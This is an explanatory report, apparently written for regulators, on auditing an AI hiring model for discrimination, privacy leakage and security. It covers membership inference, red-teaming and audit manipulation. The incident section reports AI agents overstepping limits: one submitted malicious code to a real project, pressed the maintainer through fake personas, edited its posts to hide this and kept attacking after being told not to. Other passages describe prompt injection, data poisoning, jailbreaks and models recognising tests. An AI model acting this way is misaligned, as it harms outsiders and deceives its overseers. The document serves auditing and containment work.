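The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, a few days before Ali and colleagues released their paper. It alleged that Facebook's delivery system could discriminate even when an advertiser wanted to reach everybody. The paper therefore can't have started the case, but it gave that allegation public experimental support.

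In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, and settled at the same time. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a system it calls the Variance Reduction System. While a housing advert runs, the system compares the people who have seen it with the people eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to make the two groups more alike. Meta estimates race from surnames and neighbourhoods, much as the retailer's auditors might.

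The settlement set legal targets for a fairness measure. By the end of 2023, the two audiences had to differ by no more than 10% in sex for 91.7% of the covered adverts, and by no more than 10% in estimated race for 81%. An independent reviewer checked Meta's compliance.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's system from outside the company. The system reduced the differences between groups, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The target was based on how often adverts appeared, not how many individuals saw them, and Meta could meet it by showing housing adverts less to the favoured group. A regulator that sets a maximum gap between groups in a settlement should therefore also set a minimum number of people in each group who must benefit.

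The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties or the court extended the agreement, it no longer requires Meta to run the system or let the reviewer check the results. Outsiders can still buy paired adverts to check whether the old differences return.

### From a gap to a breach of the law

The retailer's 7.5-point gap could have causes other than the model. Perhaps fewer people in group B have the forklift licence that warehouse jobs require. The team can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If the ranking changes, the name is affecting it. If it doesn't, the team can remove other details one at a time and rerun the model. If removing career breaks cuts the gap from 7.5 points to two, for example, the model's treatment of career breaks accounts for most of the gap.

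Adjusting for such details can also hide discrimination. If the team compares only applicants with the same score from a past manager, and that manager marked group B down, the gap may disappear from the analysis even though the outcomes are no fairer. The team should report the gap before and after each adjustment and explain why each detail belongs in the comparison.

In the UK and the EU, an employer can generally defend a practice that disadvantages a group if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In the US, the employer has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and can still lose if it refused an equally good alternative that did less harm. Academics can look for such an alternative by testing whether another version of the model finds equally capable workers with a smaller gap between groups.

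Regulators' response to the same statistics also changes with enforcement policy. In April 2025 a US presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal effects without proof of intent. Private plaintiffs can still bring such cases under the employment laws, so a ratio of 0.75 might lead to a lawsuit even if federal regulators don't act on it.

The law sometimes requires a test for bias regardless of what the test would find. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, even though nobody had proved that it was.

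## Testing whether a model leaks personal data

The retailer could delete its 200,000 old applications and still hold traces of them in its hiring model. If that model contains personal data, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to the model as well as to the files. The retailer would need a legal basis for keeping the model, and would have to secure it, tell applicants about it and let them exercise their rights.

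In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explained how authorities should decide whether a model is anonymous, which would put it outside the GDPR. A model designed to provide personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous. For any other model trained on personal data, authorities have to decide case by case. They should accept a claim of anonymity only if the likelihood of someone extracting a person's data directly from the model, or getting it through queries, even by accident, is "insignificant". This applies to every person in the training data, so a low average risk isn't enough if the model reveals the data of one applicant with an unusual career.

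The authority should consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The answer may therefore differ between a model that anyone can download and one that only a few employees can use. That helps the retailer, whose model is internal, but the authority should also consider people who get access without permission.

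The company has to demonstrate that its model is anonymous. The EDPB says that if the authority can't confirm that the company took effective measures, the authority can conclude that the company failed in its duty to show compliance. This may be the most useful part of the opinion for a regulator with few technical staff, because the regulator can act on poor documentation without extracting any records from the model.

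### What the CNIL asks developers to test and document

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, turned the opinion into practical guidance in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The CNIL tells developers to keep a file with any data protection impact assessment, their data protection officer's advice, the measures they took against attackers of varying strength, and the remaining risks. In most cases the file should also include the results of attacks on the finished model.

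A developer needs to run those attacks if the model shows certain warning signs, and the retailer's model would show several. CVs contain names, addresses and exact dates. Models also tend to memorise rare and repeated records first, and the CVs include both because some applicants have unusual histories and others keep reapplying. Other signs are a large number of parameters relative to the amount of training data, training without formal privacy protection, and published attacks that worked on similar models. A model with none of these signs may still be unsafe.

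One of the CNIL's examples shows how a model could leak personal data just through how confident it is. A company trains a neural network to recognise household appliances from electricity use, and only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance. The network may be much more confident about those homes than about others with the same appliance, so someone could work out which homes supplied the data.

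The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks. Suppose a hospital takes a language model trained on public web data, trains it further on pseudonymised medical reports, and finds that simple queries extract some of the web data. The hospital can stop testing there, but then it has to assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract. Or it can try more difficult attacks to find out how exposed the reports are.

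Developers should repeat the analysis regularly, because attacks improve. If someone extracts personal data from the model, the developer may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours. The developer isn't necessarily at fault if it did a proper analysis and the attacker used an unforeseeable new technique, but in serious cases the CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

### How membership inference works

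Membership inference tests whether one can tell that a given person's record was in the training data. As a measurement, it has four steps:

1. Collect records that the developer used for training, called members, and similar records that it didn't use, called non-members.
2. Give each record to the model and note a signal, such as how confident the model is. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on.
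3. Flag every record whose signal passes a threshold, which the team should already have chosen using other records.
4. Count the flagged members, which are true positives, and the flagged non-members, which are false positives.

Confidence alone can mislead, because a model may score a very conventional CV confidently even if it wasn't trained on it. Stronger attacks correct for this with reference models, also called shadow models. The attacker trains several models, some with a given record and some without it, and checks which group the real model resembles. This requires similar data and much more computing power.

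For most of the retailer's applicants, the fact that they once applied is only mildly sensitive, although a current employer might be interested. Revealing that someone was in the training data would be far more serious if the model had been trained on a register of psychiatric patients, an example from CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026).

The same document describes attribute inference, which tries to fill in a missing detail about someone. An attacker who knows most of an application could submit it several times with different explanations for a career gap and see which one makes the model most confident. The team needs to test this attack on non-members too. If it guesses their explanations equally well, the model has learned a general pattern and hasn't leaked anyone's record.

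### Why the false-positive rate should be low

Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, another name for the AUROC score that Goyal and colleagues used for detecting manipulated answers. Guessing scores 0.5. Because AUC is an average, it can hide serious leaks. If an attack identifies 1% of the retailer's 200,000 past applicants with near certainty and can only guess about the rest, it exposes 2,000 people but has an AUC of only about 0.505.

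The team can see the problem by measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. If the team allows the attack to flag only 0.1% of non-members, the attack still flags about 1.1% of members, 11 times as many as guessing would. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results this way because an attack that identifies even a small fraction of the training data with high confidence is a serious privacy risk.

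A low false-positive rate also matters because most people an attacker is curious about won't be in the data. If 100 people on a list of 10,000 applied to the retailer, an attack that flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members will flag 10 applicants and 99 other people, so the attacker can't be confident that any one of them applied. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack would flag the 10 applicants and about one other person, and the attacker could be fairly sure that each person flagged had applied.

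Membership inference attacks that score equally on one measure can differ on another. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), two attacks on a public language model both had an AUC of 0.57 when tested on scientific papers, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, one identified 4.0% of members and the other 2.7%.

### Getting a model to repeat its training data

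Training-data extraction goes further because the attacker gets the record itself. Lausson (2026) recalls in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that making ChatGPT repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it output training data.

To measure extraction, a team can give a language model the first half of each of 1,000 training records and count how often it reproduces the second half word for word. The team should repeat the test with records from outside the training data, because a capable model can complete a common phrase such as "I am a hard-working team player" without having memorised anyone's CV. The report should state the number of attempts per record, since a model may reveal data only after many attempts.

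An auditor can show that a model leaks personal data by extracting a single real applicant's private details from it and confirming them against the training data. The CNIL notes in its guidance that failing to extract any personal data doesn't rule out a leak.

The retailer's model outputs only scores, so it can't reproduce a CV, but an attacker may still be able to reconstruct parts of a record. In the CNIL's example, the attacker starts with random pixels and gets a facial recognition model's score for how likely they are to show a certain man. The attacker then keeps adjusting the pixels to raise the score until a blurry but recognisable face appears. This is easiest with white-box access, because the attacker can use the model's gradients to choose each adjustment.

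### Differential privacy

All these attacks depend on one person's record changing how the model behaves. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on that change. Suppose the retailer trains the model once with Amira's application and once without it. For every possible result, a differentially private training method guarantees that

> probability with her record ≤ e^ε × probability without her record

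and that the same holds with the two swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At zero, her application makes no difference at all, and larger values allow a larger difference. Many practical versions also allow a tiny probability, δ, that the limit fails, which the calculation below leaves out.

Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much any single record can influence each step of training and then adding random noise. The noise tends to make the model less accurate, which is one reason many developers don't use it.

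The guarantee covers every result, including "the attack flags this record". The chance of flagging a member therefore can't exceed e^ε times the chance of flagging a non-member. Rearranging this gives an auditor a way to estimate ε from an attack:

> ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

Suppose an attack on the retailer's model flags 100 of 1,000 known training records and 10 of 1,000 others. The true-positive rate is 10% and the false-positive rate is 1%, so the ratio is 10. The estimated privacy loss is at least the natural logarithm of that ratio, or about 2.3. If someone thought there was a 50% chance that Amira's application was in the training data, a flag would raise the odds to 10 to 1 in favor.

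The team only tested a sample, though. At 95% confidence overall, the true-positive rate could be as low as 8.2% and the false-positive rate as high as 1.8%. That reduces the ratio to about 4.5 and the lower bound to about 1.5.

If the retailer had claimed that its training method guaranteed an ε of 1, this result would be good evidence against the claim, and the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the software. If the retailer had claimed an ε of 8, the result would neither refute nor confirm the claim. If it had never used differential privacy, there would be no claim to test, but the result would still show that the model leaks.

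### What the bound assumes

The figure of 1.5 holds only if the 2,000 results are independent, which isn't the case when the same person applies more than once. Here too, the team should count people rather than applications.

A harder problem is that all the results come from one model, so an accident in its training could affect hundreds of them at once. Differential privacy compares what would happen over many training runs, with and without a record. A stricter audit would therefore retrain the model many times. Alternatively, auditors could toss a coin for each test record to decide whether to include it in a single training run, then use a formula that allows for dependence between the results. A regulator that investigates an existing model often can't do either, so it should state next to the number that it assumes the results are independent.

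The number of records also limits what the test can find. With 1,000 in each group, even a perfect attack would support a lower bound of only about 5.6.

A failed attack sets no upper limit on leakage. Suppose the attack flags 10 records in each group. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the team has learned only that ε is at least zero, which is true of every model. A better attack might still find a serious leak. The EDPB likewise says that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks in that test.

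An upper limit on privacy loss has to come from a mathematical proof about the training method, and it holds only if the software follows that method correctly. Attacks are a good way to catch software that doesn't. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Meta that estimates privacy loss using membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks. A regulator could accept a company's results from such a tool as a starting point, but should choose the records for at least one test itself.

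### Do the tests detect membership or the age of the text?

Researchers disagree about whether many published membership tests for large language models measured membership at all. Developers often don't reveal their training data, so researchers had to guess which texts were members. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, treated Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. An attack that separated the two groups might have detected training data or only the difference in the articles' ages.

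Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this with "blind" classifiers, which look at the text but never at the model. On WikiMIA, a classifier that only considered which words an article contained found 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. Looking for dates in the text found 52.3%, while the best published attack, which had access to a model, found 43.2%.

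The blind classifiers beat the best published attacks on all eight datasets examined, including some whose creators had tried to make the groups alike. In one of those, the members were scientific papers from February 2023 and the non-members were papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain the term "GPT-4" or a phrase from a conference template. The blind classifier scored only 2.7% against 2.5% on that dataset, but an attack that uses the model should beat one that doesn't.

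These results show that the earlier tests couldn't establish whether language models keep their training data private, so later researchers tried to build fairer comparisons.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, attacked models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. In most settings, the attacks barely beat guessing whether a text was in the training data. The researchers give two reasons. The models were trained on a huge amount of text only a few times, and text in the training data is hard to distinguish from text outside it, since a news article outside the data may share whole paragraphs with one inside it.

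Weak attacks may also have been part of the reason. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used an attack that needs much more computation and relies on reference models, which they trained on more than 20 billion tokens (word fragments). It worked on language models with up to a billion parameters, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An auditor who had tried only weaker attacks could have missed this leak.

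To get comparable groups, Wang and colleagues took copies of the Pythia models saved partway through training. They used text the models had already been trained on as members and text from later in training as non-members. Developers shuffle training data, so the two groups should be similar. The researchers' blind classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the groups were well matched. None of the six attacks scored significantly above 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

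With 1,000 texts in each group, their test would probably have missed an AUC much below 0.53. They also didn't have enough compute to try the most demanding attack. Their result is strong evidence that low-compute attacks on these models reveal little on average, but it doesn't rule out small leaks or better attacks.

In the largest comparison, *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data and up to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality, and removed non-members that overlapped too much with the training data. The best attacks had an average AUC of only 0.68. One of these was among the oldest and simplest attacks. It compares how predictable a text is to the model with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

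That average combines very different results for different kinds of data. On purpose-built sets of maths problems, the more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. On one set of school maths problems, the five best attacks against the largest model averaged 0.97. A regulator therefore shouldn't accept "membership inference doesn't work on language models" as a general defence.

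Shi and colleagues also repeated the tests without matching the groups. The AUC of individual attacks changed by up to 0.42. On one collection of web pages about maths, one attack's AUC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. A badly chosen comparison group can therefore hide a real leak or suggest one that doesn't exist.

### Choosing the records for the retailer

A regulator can avoid much of this trouble because it can order the retailer to list the applications it used to train the model. Developers usually set aside a random share of their data to check how well a model works. If the retailer did that, the applications it set aside make excellent non-members, because they differ from the training applications only by chance. The regulator should ask for that list at the start, along with the model's exact scores, because rankings carry much less information.

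If the retailer trained the model on every application it had, the team may have to use applications that arrived after training for comparison. These could mention new job titles or a new store, so the team should first train a blind classifier, which has no access to the model, to distinguish them from the training applications. If the classifier can do so, a successful attack on the model proves little. If the retailer saved a copy of the model from partway through training, the team could also try Wang and colleagues' method.

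The regulator can infer little about this model from the weak results for large language models. Duan and colleagues attributed those results to a huge dataset and few passes through it, while the retailer has 200,000 applications and may have gone through them many times. That makes memorisation more likely, but not certain. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the effective attacks scored only 0.50 to 0.62 on the chat data used in the later stages of training.

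The test itself also involves personal data, because a successful attack gives the university team information about real applicants. The CNIL told volunteers testing its own software to find a legal basis first, work in a secure environment, limit who has access, log what they do, and never use the results to make decisions about individuals. The same conditions would fit well in the terms of reference for the retailer's audit.

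### PANAME

The CNIL has also helped build a free tool for these tests. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced the project in June 2025 and planned for it to last 18 months. The name stands for Privacy Auditing of AI Models. PEReN, the French government's data science team for regulators, was mainly responsible for writing the software. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributed its knowledge of attacks, and IPoP, an academic project led by Inria, provided scientific direction. The CNIL managed the project and handled the legal side.

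Researchers had published attacks for about a decade, but the work was scattered, the code often needed a lot of development before a company could use it, and there was no standard way to run the tests. The partners wanted to solve these problems. In early 2026 the CNIL invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to try the software on their own models, without pay. It held a workshop for them on 13 April.

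The partners released the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026. Aubard's *PANAME* (2026) describes five steps in each audit: connect to the model, set up the datasets, run the attack, calculate the risk and generate a report. The software works with models on the auditor's own computer and models the auditor can reach only over the internet. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* adds that the library includes membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction attacks, with black-box or white-box access.

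About 30 companies tried it before release, and the CNIL described their feedback as very positive. But neither Aubard nor Data Governance Signal reports how many of their models leaked, or how often the attacks caught a known leak. The partners plan a scientific challenge and a workshop in early 2027. The challenge could provide these figures if it includes models whose leaks the organisers already know.

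PANAME could save a university team weeks of programming. A regulator could also ask several companies to run the same tests, then compare their results. But companies may learn to pass a standard test without fixing leaks it doesn't check for. The CNIL warns that a negative result doesn't rule out a leak, so a company can't use that result as proof that its model is anonymous.

The team still has to supply the members and non-members in the second step. If the retailer chooses them, it could pick ordinary applications that the model is unlikely to have memorised and leave out the rare ones. The regulator's team should therefore draw a random sample and add a separate group of unusual applicants, since the law protects them too.

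## Testing for security

Averages are useful to a regulator for assessing discrimination but much less so for assessing security, because an attacker looks for the worst case and then repeats it. Suppose the university team runs 10,000 ordinary CVs through the retailer's model, and the model ranks only one of them absurdly high, because of an odd phrase. The error rate is only 0.01%, but anyone who discovers the phrase can put it in every application and share it with friends.

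Security auditors therefore have to look for the worst case themselves. In red-teaming, a team tries to make a system fail, as an attacker would. The team first describes the attacker, chooses which part of the system to test and sets a budget. Then it runs the tests, confirms each finding and reports it to the system's owner.

### Describing the attacker

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. The team needs one because almost any system fails against somebody with unlimited time and the administrator's password. The retailer has several plausible attackers:

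| Attacker | What they can do | What they want | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant | Send a few applications and see which ones lead to an interview | An interview | Altered inputs or hidden instructions |
| A recruitment agency | Send hundreds of applications a year, which the retailer may later use for training | Better rankings for its clients | Poisoned training data |
| A rival software company | Send thousands of fake applications, or pay an employee for the files | A copy of the model | Theft |

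An altered input contains a change that a recruiter would ignore but that affects the model's decision. Hidden instructions are a problem if the retailer built its model on a language model. Such a model receives the retailer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions hidden in the CV. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker gets misleading records into the training data and the next version of the model learns from them. In October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. Working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, it found that about 250 planted documents could make language models of very different sizes respond to a secret trigger. That number doesn't apply to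 a model that ranks CVs, but the retailer retrains its model every spring and should know who can add records to the training data.

An attacker can copy the model's files. Imitating the model through queries would be slow here, because applicants learn only whether they got an interview. With either copy, the attacker could practise the other attacks in private.

The threat model also gives the team a claim to test. For the applicant, it might be:

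> Someone who sends no more than ten applications cannot move a CV from the bottom half of its batch into the top 10% without changing the qualifications or experience on it.

The regulator should check the assumption that an attacker gets ten tries against the retailer's records. If some people apply to 40 stores, or applicants swap tips online, a real attacker gets many more.

### Choosing the part to test

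Whether an attack succeeds depends on the software, data and staff around the model as well as the model itself. Other software turns each CV into text before the model processes it, and that software could discard any text a human reader can't see. The data supply includes everything the retailer might use in the spring retraining. A recruiter who opens a top-ranked CV and finds nonsense can stop an attack that worked on the model.

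Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. They want audits of advanced AI companies to cover software, computing hardware and governance, including the risk of theft of models and user data. The retailer needs a more modest audit. If the team has time for only two parts, it should probably test the path from an uploaded CV to the recruiter's screen first, because every applicant can reach it, and then check who can alter the training data.

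### Budget, confirmation and disclosure

A budget for red-teaming covers working hours, computing power and the number of attempts, and it affects the result because a team that stops early will find fewer flaws. AISI showed in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable AI agents appeared to be in tests. A regulator should therefore base the budget on the resources the attacker in the threat model could have, and ask the team to report how many flaws it had found after a tenth of the budget, after half and at the end. If the team was still finding new flaws on the last day, there are probably more.

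The team then has to confirm each apparent success. It can submit the altered CV and an unaltered copy 20 times each to the same version of the model. If the altered CV reaches the top group 18 times and the unaltered copy never does, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The team should also try the alteration on 50 other CVs to learn whether the weakness is general or specific to one document. A second person should be able to repeat the tests from the written notes.

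When the team confirms a flaw, it should send the regulator and the retailer a private flaw report without waiting for the final report, because somebody may already be exploiting the flaw.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose the team makes 300 independent attempts to push a CV into the top group, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

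> (1 − p)^300

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1%. The upper bound is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

If a million applications contained attempts like these, a 1% success rate would mean about 10,000 successful attacks. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To lower the upper bound from 1% to ten in a million, the team would need to make 300,000 attempts with no successes.

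The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but 300 rewordings of one idea are closer to a single attempt. More importantly, as with the privacy attacks, the bound covers only attempts like those the team made. If all 300 attempts only changed the wording, they provide no evidence about a CV in an unusual file format.

### Attackers who adapt

Companies often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) instead tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against hidden instructions and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Failed attacks were used to improve the next attempt. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the tailored attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. More than 500 people also joined a red-teaming competition,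 and between them they beat every defence they faced.

AISI's evaluations of 22 anonymised models were much larger, involving 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and perform illicit tasks, according to Raconteur. These attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and every model was vulnerable.

That is a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, which isn't directly comparable to the 90% in the first study, because that study counted how often an attacker eventually succeeded, after as many tries as the method allowed. At 3.4% per attempt, someone who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. A company that advertises a low rate per attempt should also say how many attempts an attacker gets.

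Neither study tested hiring software. The researchers who broke the 12 defences had plenty of computing power and often knew how the defence worked, while most of the retailer's applicants have neither. But automation is narrowing that difference. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and each jailbreak works on many different requests.

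If the retailer's supplier reports that its filter blocked all 500 attacks on a standard list, the regulator should ask whether anyone then studied the filter and tried again. The university team can do that itself. It should record which attempts it made before and after learning about the filter, since the difference in results shows how much the defence depends on secrecy.

### A test that reached real people

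Security testing can also harm people outside the audit. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing AI agents with a hacking challenge on a simulated network, which it ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse to test the models' full capabilities.

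In ten of the runs, an agent took actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It created fake personas to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. In another run, a Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its GitHub login details so that other agents in the same test could use them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

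AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of resulting harm. It accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that the agent could not solve the challenge within its intended limits. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the attacks on outsiders, because they also happened in runs where the agents had everything they needed.

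### Replaying the attack

AISI's researchers then tried to find out what would have stopped the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned Mythos 5 to the moment before it submitted the malicious code. This time another program simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers inserted up to 16 statements into the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

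With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model's reasoning often justified its actions on the grounds that the maintainer was part of the simulation. The evidence it cited most often was a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument like this, all of them for continuing. An auditor who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning could be persuaded by the same arguments.

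Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through each of them several times. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
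| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 has the same record as the retailer's model in the invented example, with no successes in 300 attempts. But these attempts were 100 challenges, each run three times. If the repeats add little new information, the upper bound is closer to 3% than 1%. Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers can't say whether the models had improved or had recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is similarly hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it received were fake.

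AISI was investigating its own accident, which would normally call for some caution, but Anthropic published a separate analysis and AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for independent review.

### What containment auditors need

The risk in testing comes from any AI agent the university team uses to look for weaknesses, and from the test applications, because the retailer's model only scores CVs and can't attack anyone. If the team sends 300 doctored CVs to the live system, some may push real applicants out of the top group. The retailer might then include the doctored CVs in its spring retraining, which would poison the model. The team should test a separate copy, or label every fake application and make sure the retailer deletes it.

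A team that uses an agent needs stronger precautions:

- Block internet access unless the test needs it, and then allow only named sites. AISI used to leave access open for this kind of test and now requires a reason.
- Check the barrier before the test starts. In four earlier incidents, Anthropic explains, its models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them.
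- Don't depend on the prompt or the model's own safeguards. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, gives this warning, and the three attacks that followed an explicit prohibition support it.
- Give the agent passwords that expire quickly and that the team can cancel at once.
- Have a person or program watch the test as it happens, with the power to stop it. The Australian guidance also tells organisations to rehearse the emergency shutdown.
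- Make sure that the agent can complete the task by permitted means.
- Keep complete logs. Anthropic was able to search its old transcripts for similar cases, including 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious as the four.

The test machine shouldn't hold unnecessary information about the audit. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite precautions, an agent in an isolated environment had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it.

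These controls take time to build, even for a specialist institute. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It was ready to resume most evaluation work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A small laboratory that can't build such controls should have people write the attacks, or ask the regulator for a suitable facility.

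Auditors can also become targets, because a copy of the retailer's model and notes on how to fool it are exactly what the attackers in the threat model want. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, studied this problem as it affects outside evaluators of advanced models, with support from Google, which has its own models to protect. Louise Marie Hurel, who co-wrote the report, says the risks remain poorly mapped and include leaked intellectual property and state-sponsored hackers, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. The university team should keep its attack notes apart from the model and delete both on an agreed date.

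### What the team can certify

The team can certify that a flaw exists. One alteration that reliably lifts weak CVs into the top group is enough to prove it, no matter how many other attempts failed.

The audit team can also certify that a fix works against a known attack, if it repeats the original attack on the repaired system and then tries close variations, because the retailer may have blocked one phrase without fixing the underlying weakness. A fix can cause new problems. If the new filter rejects CVs with unusual formatting, it may reject more disabled applicants who use special templates, so the team should rerun the discrimination tests.

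No amount of red-teaming can certify that no flaws remain. The retailer will want to say that its model "passed a security audit", so the team should give it a more exact sentence to quote:

Three testers with black-box access spent ten working days making 300 attempts to get version 4.2 to place weak CVs in the top 10% of their batch. None succeeded. The testers did not examine the training data or the risk of theft.

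The finding should also have an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. For the retailer, obvious triggers would be a new version of the model, new software for reading CVs, or a published attack on similar models.

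## Checking that the system tested is the system in use

A finding that 300 attacks failed against version 4.2 of the retailer's model matters to applicants only if version 4.2 is the model that ranks them. An audit can be right about the system it tested and wrong about the one people face:

- The company may give the auditors a special version of the model.
- It may use one model for everybody but alter some answers when a query looks like part of an audit.
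- It may update the model after the audit. This can be innocent, since the retailer retrains its model every spring.
- The model may recognise a test and behave differently, even if nobody at the company intended that.

Audit manipulation means giving auditors answers that differ from those ordinary users get. Carmakers provide the best-known precedent.

### The Volkswagen case

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads, using portable equipment in the cars. Regulators normally tested cars on rollers in a laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory.

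The academic engineers published their results in May 2014 but couldn't explain them. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, which did not bring emissions within the limit. It admitted the truth in September 2015, only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models. Its software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise a laboratory test, and only then turned the pollution controls fully on.

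### Changing six answers

In the earlier discrimination example, the retailer's model passed 300 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 90 of 400 in group B. Suppose the team submits those 1,400 applications through a test interface, and the retailer changes some of group B's rejections to passes:

| | Group B passes | Gap | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real decisions | 90 of 400 | 7.5 points | 0.75 |
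| Six answers changed | 96 of 400 | 6 points | 0.80 |
| Thirty answers changed | 120 of 400 | 0 | 1.00 |

Six false answers are enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, and 30 remove the gap, but real applicants in group B still pass only 22.5% of the time.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, proved that the company must change at least this many answers:

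> (true gap − permitted gap) × number of people in the smaller group

For the retailer, that is 0.075 × 400 = 30 changes if the permitted gap is zero. Cheating is easier with a smaller group because it takes fewer changes. If the team had tested only 40 people from group B, three would have been enough.

The retailer could choose applicants just below the pass mark, so that each false answer looks like a borderline decision. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a company can produce the false answers with published techniques for making a model fairer, applying them only to the auditor's queries.

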